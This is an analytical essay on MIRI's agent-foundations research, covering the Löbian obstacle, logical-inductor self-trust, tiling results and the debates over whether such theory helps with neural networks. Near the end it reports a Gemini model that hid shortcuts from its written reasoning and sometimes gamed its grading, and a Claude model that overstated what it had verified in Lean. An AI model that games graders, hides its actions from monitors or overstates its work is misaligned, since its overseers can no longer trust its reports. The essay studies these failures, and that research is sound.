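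A logical inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic learns to trust it, within limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and any large enough n, the inductor on day n assigns probability close to 1 to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. The same holds for ZFC if ZFC is consistent. A logical inductor can therefore come to rely on a stronger theory than the one it starts from, whereas an agent on the descending ladder can certify only weaker ones. But the inductor never becomes certain that either theory has no proof of a contradiction of any length.

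Logical induction also handles the 50% sentence. Suppose X says that the inductor's own price for X on day n is below 50%. Traders buy X when its price is clearly below 50% and sell when it is clearly above, so the price approaches 50% as n grows. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50% it will fall on.

The result that matters most here is the self-trust theorem. Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities today and Pₘ its probabilities on some later day. Eₙ is today's expected value, and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. I is a smoothed indicator, which is 0 if the later probability is no higher than p and rises to 1 as that probability moves slightly above p. Then:

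> Eₙ[φ · I(Pₘ(φ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[I(Pₘ(φ) > p)]

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows". Dividing both sides by the expected value on the right gives a rougher but more readable version:

> Eₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the inductor supposes that it will later assign φ a probability above 95%, it assigns φ at least 95% under that supposition, even if its current probability for φ is low. It treats the later probability as well founded.

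The theorem allows the exceptions that Christiano wanted. Suppose φ states that its own later probability will be below 50%. If the inductor supposes that the later probability will be *exactly* 50%, it can tell that φ is false, so it gives φ a probability near 0 rather than adopting the later probability. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ a probability of roughly 50%. The theorem would be false if it used a sharp cut-off instead of the smoothed indicator.

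### From trusting beliefs to approving successors

This is a much better model of self-trust than a proof-based agent has, but it doesn't determine which successors an agent should approve. The theorem is about the probabilities an inductor will itself later assign to mathematical sentences. A successor may use a different algorithm or have different goals, and if its goals are wrong, accurate beliefs make it more dangerous.

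Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method is not a decision-making algorithm. To decide whether to build B, an agent has to judge what would happen in each case, including the one its choice rules out. The bet example shows how badly this can go. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that is. An agent that must decide today whether to build a successor it can't later switch off doesn't know whether its self-trust is accurate yet.

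Trusting its later beliefs also doesn't ensure that an agent will act. In the procrastination paradox, each version of an agent leaves a button for the next version to press. Suppose every version is 99% sure that a later one will press it, and expects later versions to be 99% sure as well. Each version's probability then matches the probability it expects later versions to have, as it should for a logical inductor, but this match alone doesn't stop the agent from putting off pressing the button forever.

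### Tiling after 2024

Abram Demski has continued the work on tiling with probabilistic agents. When he advertised for collaborators in November 2024, he knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts still working on it. LessWrong's *tiling agents* lists a lecture series he gave in January 2025.

A reader of the 2024 advertisement asked whether the Löbian obstacle was important for AI that doesn't rewrite itself completely, since developers could keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI underneath became very powerful, which might make its behaviour easier to reason about. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents could be strong enough and the solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove each action safe. But the fixed top level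 did not reassure him, because a learning algorithm that nobody understands might produce agents inside the system that want to improve themselves.

So one of the few people still working on tiling agrees with the critics that proof-based agents are the wrong model, yet he still considers self-trust an open problem. The tiling theorem that he published with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025 shows how much of it remains open. It concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every observation it might make. Under the theorem's assumptions, no action m that modifies the agent has a higher expected utility than the best action a that leaves it unchanged:

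> E(utility | m) ≤ max E(utility | a)

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* explains that the proof assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent doesn't need to trust a successor's later deductions, because it has already made them. The theorem therefore does not address the central difficulty of Vingean reflection.

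*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove this assumption. If one of the agent's estimates is off by at most ε, self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving things alone. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the agent can keep making mistakes forever even as its average error shrinks. For example, an agent that errs on every decision whose number is a perfect square (the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on) makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million decisions. Its error rate keeps falling, but one of its mistakes could be approving a bad successor.

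Other researchers still work with proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program at first fails to prove itself safe, but a small change restores its self-trust.

As of 2026, Demski and Anson Berns are modelling trust between logical inductors to find out when humans can justifiably trust an AI. Demski acknowledges large gaps between their model and reality. For example, it doesn't cover self-fulfilling predictions or whether a trained AI would adopt the goal its designers chose. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, this research could eventually produce advice for engineers who work on large language models.

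### How well does AI judge its own work?

Christiano's argument depends on A being a good estimator. He says that if A estimates as well as humans do, it won't predictably overestimate or underestimate the value of a successor. But humans make predictable errors, such as underestimating how long their projects will take, and an agent that estimates only as well as we do could make similar ones.

Choosing among many possible successors makes this worse. Suppose an agent considers 100 changes to its code, none of which makes any difference, and its estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The estimates are right on average, but the best-looking change will typically appear to be worth about 2.5 points. An ideal reasoner would correct for this, but it would have to know how unreliable its estimates are.

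Current language models can overrate their own work, as Demski has seen in his research on tiling. He and Berns used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop proofs about trust between logical inductors and to check them in Lean. He found the model useful enough to keep making progress, but several times the Lean checks revealed big gaps between the model's claims and what it had verified.

This example suggests that a probabilistic agent could approve a bad successor through ordinary overconfidence, which has nothing to do with Löb's theorem. Lean could expose the gaps in Demski's project because it checks each proof independently of the model that wrote it. Nobody has a comparable checker for the claim that a new AI system will serve its designers' goals. The example doesn't refute Christiano, though, because his argument is about an AI that estimates as well as humans. Human researchers also oversell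 their results, and a model that overstates what it has proved might give a more accurate estimate if someone asked it for a probability.

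## Does a theory of ideal reasoning apply to AI systems that are learned from data?

Engineers choose a neural network's structure, its training data and a measure of error. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, a little at a time to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network reasons. The designers of a proof-based agent, by contrast, start from a formal theory and build the agent to follow it. So someone can accept that self-trust is an unsolved problem in the theory of reasoning and still doubt that solving it would make a neural network any safer.

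Open Philanthropy's advisers had this doubt about MIRI's research in 2016, and Dewey expanded on it the following year.

### The 2016 review

MIRI picked five of its best recent results for the review. Open Philanthropy relied on four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the neural network researcher Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it would make AI safer.

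The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years.

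The judgement about progress has little bearing on the Löbian obstacle, because four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. The other, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem provers that reason about themselves, was about reflection, and its one outside reviewer found it impressive work that few computer scientists could have done. The 2013 tiling paper was too old to be included. The judgement about relevance does apply to the obstacle, because it was about the whole agenda.

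Open Philanthropy called that second judgement particularly tentative. It had trouble finding people qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. That may have been true, but it also meant that an unfavourable review could hardly count against MIRI.

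Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because its assessment might be wrong, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to AI alignment when few others were working on it.

### Dewey's estimates

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD as a whole. He listed Vingean reflection among its topics but never discussed Löb's theorem, so his argument applies to the obstacle only if it applies to HRAD in general.

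He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found the existing formal theories of reasoning unsatisfying and thought people should be very worried about building advanced AI without an account of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he gave HRAD only about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, assuming it matured and they did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising. These were rough guesses, and he said he expected parts of the essay to turn out wrong.

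His first reason was the lack of a precedent. Dewey understood HRAD as a search for sets of axioms that fully specify how some part of reasoning should work. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a description like this to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered that much weaker support than MIRI needed.

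He also thought such descriptions fit machine learning badly. In theory, one might describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. The description could be correct and still not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail. Engineers would also have to approximate the axioms to use them, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

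Dewey's remaining reason was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. This could have been because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought something like that had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he considered good philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility (designing an AI to accept correction), which makes MIRI's outsider status a less convincing explanation for their lack of interest in HRAD. A commenter who worked in machine learning replied that most of the field had never heard of these problems.

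Dewey instead preferred to train AI systems directly on human reasoning, using demonstrations and feedback. He argued that if people would approve of each step in a system's reasoning, the system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. He quoted Christiano's argument that a rough model of human preferences is enough for such a system to ask before acting and to avoid manipulating people, which gives its users a chance to correct it.

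### Small mistakes and useful theories

Dewey had summarised MIRI's case as the claim that even minor design mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. Soares, replying to the essay, preferred to say that some choices look small early in a project but make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. Errors in locating the end of the text can let a program read or overwrite adjacent memory, and such errors were still a major source of security flaws decades later.

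The example shows that early choices can be hard to reverse, but not that HRAD is the way to find the bad ones. A programmer could have seen the weakness in C's design without a complete theory of computation. Soares also didn't expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its developers would see it was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

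Soares cited Bayesian probability theory as a precedent, since researchers use it to justify and analyse machine-learning methods. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. Another commenter suggested temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "a process that asks for access to a file eventually gets it". Engineers use it to design programs in which many processes run at once, although it covers only requirements of this kind.

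Both are useful theories, but neither is a complete description of an AI system, which is what Dewey was asking about. Like temporal logic, a solution to the Löbian obstacle would probably cover one aspect of a system, in this case how the system can justify relying on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. But engineers can apply temporal logic because they know which processes their program contains. They usually can't identify the part of a trained network that decides whether to trust a later version of the network.

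### Could theory change which kind of AI comes first?

In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares attributed most of the difference in priorities to two disagreements. One was about how hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The other was about how easily basic research could change what kind of transformative AI people build first, which Soares thought was easier.

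One reviewer wanted more research like double Q-learning. Q-learning trains a system to estimate how valuable each action is, but it tends to overestimate. Double Q-learning corrects this and had recently improved the performance of deep-learning systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He hoped for a change as large as the one from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. In its 2016 fundraising post, MIRI described alignable AI designs as a small target in a very large space. It wanted to give developers ideas that would lead them towards that target.

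The reviewers were asking whether HRAD would help with deep learning, while Soares hoped to offer an alternative to it. Poor fit with machine learning is therefore a less damaging objection, but MIRI's plan was also more ambitious, because the theory had to be right and lead to practical methods before deep learning produced very powerful AI.

Wei Dai questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach. He argued that it had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's, so it might look better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. He also expected many of the problems with his approach to come up in MIRI's eventually. For example, logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

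Wei Dai also pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another commenter couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Wei Dai replied with a list of people from MIRI's research forum. Wei Dai's criticism is fair, though a panel drawn from that forum would have had the opposite bias.

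### Reasoning that designers don't see

Jessica Taylor, who worked on machine learning at MIRI, offered a more specific reason to think that HRAD matters for learned systems. She distinguished between top-level reasoning, which the designers understand, and subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers by default don't understand. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the procedure that trains the networks. The subsystem reasoning is whatever a trained network does to get from a board position to a suggested move.

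Taylor reconstructed MIRI's concern in steps:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's course decisively will be good at planning by predicting consequences.
2. Ordinary AI development won't produce this kind of planning at the top level.
3. The planning will therefore happen in a subsystem.
4. A planner that arises this way will have a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
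5. Ordinary AI development will therefore lead to catastrophe.

On this account, HRAD is an attempt to understand good planning well enough to put it at the top level, where designers can see it. Soares, commenting on Taylor's summary, said he did not believe people had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI. He would have been less worried if nobody could build one without that understanding.

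This is a better answer to the objection about learned systems than the comparison with C, because it starts from the fact that designers don't understand what a network has learned. The second step has held up well, because large language models plan, and the planning is in the trained network, not the training procedure. The fourth step is much weaker. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the summary, initially thought, though he was unsure, that training would in many cases push the planner's goal towards something reasonable. Taylor answered that it might not, because an AI can perform well in training with many different final goals.

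Even if every step is right, the argument is a reason to want a theory of good planning, not a reason to focus on Löb's theorem in particular. Taylor noted that MIRI chose topics within that theory mostly on the basis of intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

### Four arguments for HRAD

People disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what HRAD was supposed to achieve. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments for HRAD and collects the main objections to each.

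| Argument | What HRAD would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about AI safety | It might speed up AI development more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts; inexact ideas may be too far removed from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI | No such theory may exist, or it may be too costly to use |
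| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any AI agent will do, however people build it | The same as for precise specification |

Rice and Manheim read Dewey as objecting to precise specification, or possibly to prediction. They found that several MIRI researchers had argued for HRAD on the basis of deconfusion, but none on the basis of prediction. Dewey's point about the resources needed to apply axioms therefore doesn't answer the argument that MIRI's researchers made most often.

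Work on the Löbian obstacle is best seen as deconfusion, which Soares (2018) describes in MIRI's *2018 Update* as learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares lists early statements of the obstacle among MIRI's contributions to deconfusion. The 2013 tiling paper showed that a proof-based AI can't approve an equally strong successor just by checking its code, as someone might have assumed before. But this is a modest benefit for people who work on neural networks, since they weren't planning to rely on such proofs.

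### What happened to MIRI's research

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine-learning researcher regarded in the field as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The new evidence was about MIRI's work on probabilities, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention Löb's theorem.

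The 2016 grant had rested partly on hopes for MIRI's new machine learning agenda. According to the *Agent foundations* page on Issa Rice's wiki, MIRI cancelled that agenda when Taylor and a colleague left. From 2017 it concentrated on new research that relied more on engineering. Soares explained that one aim was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent, which would have given developers a different foundation for building AI. He also said that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

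In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) quoted this in a strategy update and said it had since prioritized policy and public communication. In June of that year, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered extinction extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

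MIRI and its critics thus came to agree that agent foundations research probably wouldn't help in time, but they disagreed about the implications. Dewey had expected other alignment research to make HRAD largely unnecessary, while MIRI concluded that nobody would solve alignment soon enough.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion still thought the Agent Foundations team had clearly been worth funding at the time. The employee also said that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's main claim was that any sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to align, and deep learning only made this worse. A critic replied that nobody could establish this without specific assumptions about how the technology works. The employee's defence is reasonable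 for the general warning about AI, but less so for the Löbian obstacle, which depends on how an agent reasons.

### The predictions in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on data. Ten of the advisers' 20 years remain, but AI has developed in the way they thought HRAD was least likely to help with. So far, basic research has not redirected the field as Soares hoped. His other claim, that smarter-than-human AI is very hard to align without a principled understanding of its reasoning, is still unresolved.

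Dewey also expected that if a lack of basic theory left developers exposed to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would appear early, before AI systems were powerful enough to do enormous damage. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating.

Some alignment failures have appeared early. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but it hadn't necessarily taken fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon also tried to game its grading, although it didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do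 so.

Google's researchers found the problem with the penalty by comparing what the model did with what it wrote, as Dewey would have hoped. But the result is awkward for the research he preferred, which was training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. In this run, penalising reasoning that people disapproved of made the written reasoning a less accurate account of what the model did. Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It was a single accident, and a penalty on shortcuts is much cruder than what Dewey had in mind, but it shows that approval of the visible steps is weak evidence about the hidden ones, which was Taylor's concern about subsystems.

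The accident had nothing to do with Löb's theorem. An agent limited by the Löbian obstacle would reject good successors because it couldn't prove them safe. Google's model was responding to a penalty that its developers had applied in the wrong place, and they could diagnose the mistake without a theory of self-trust.
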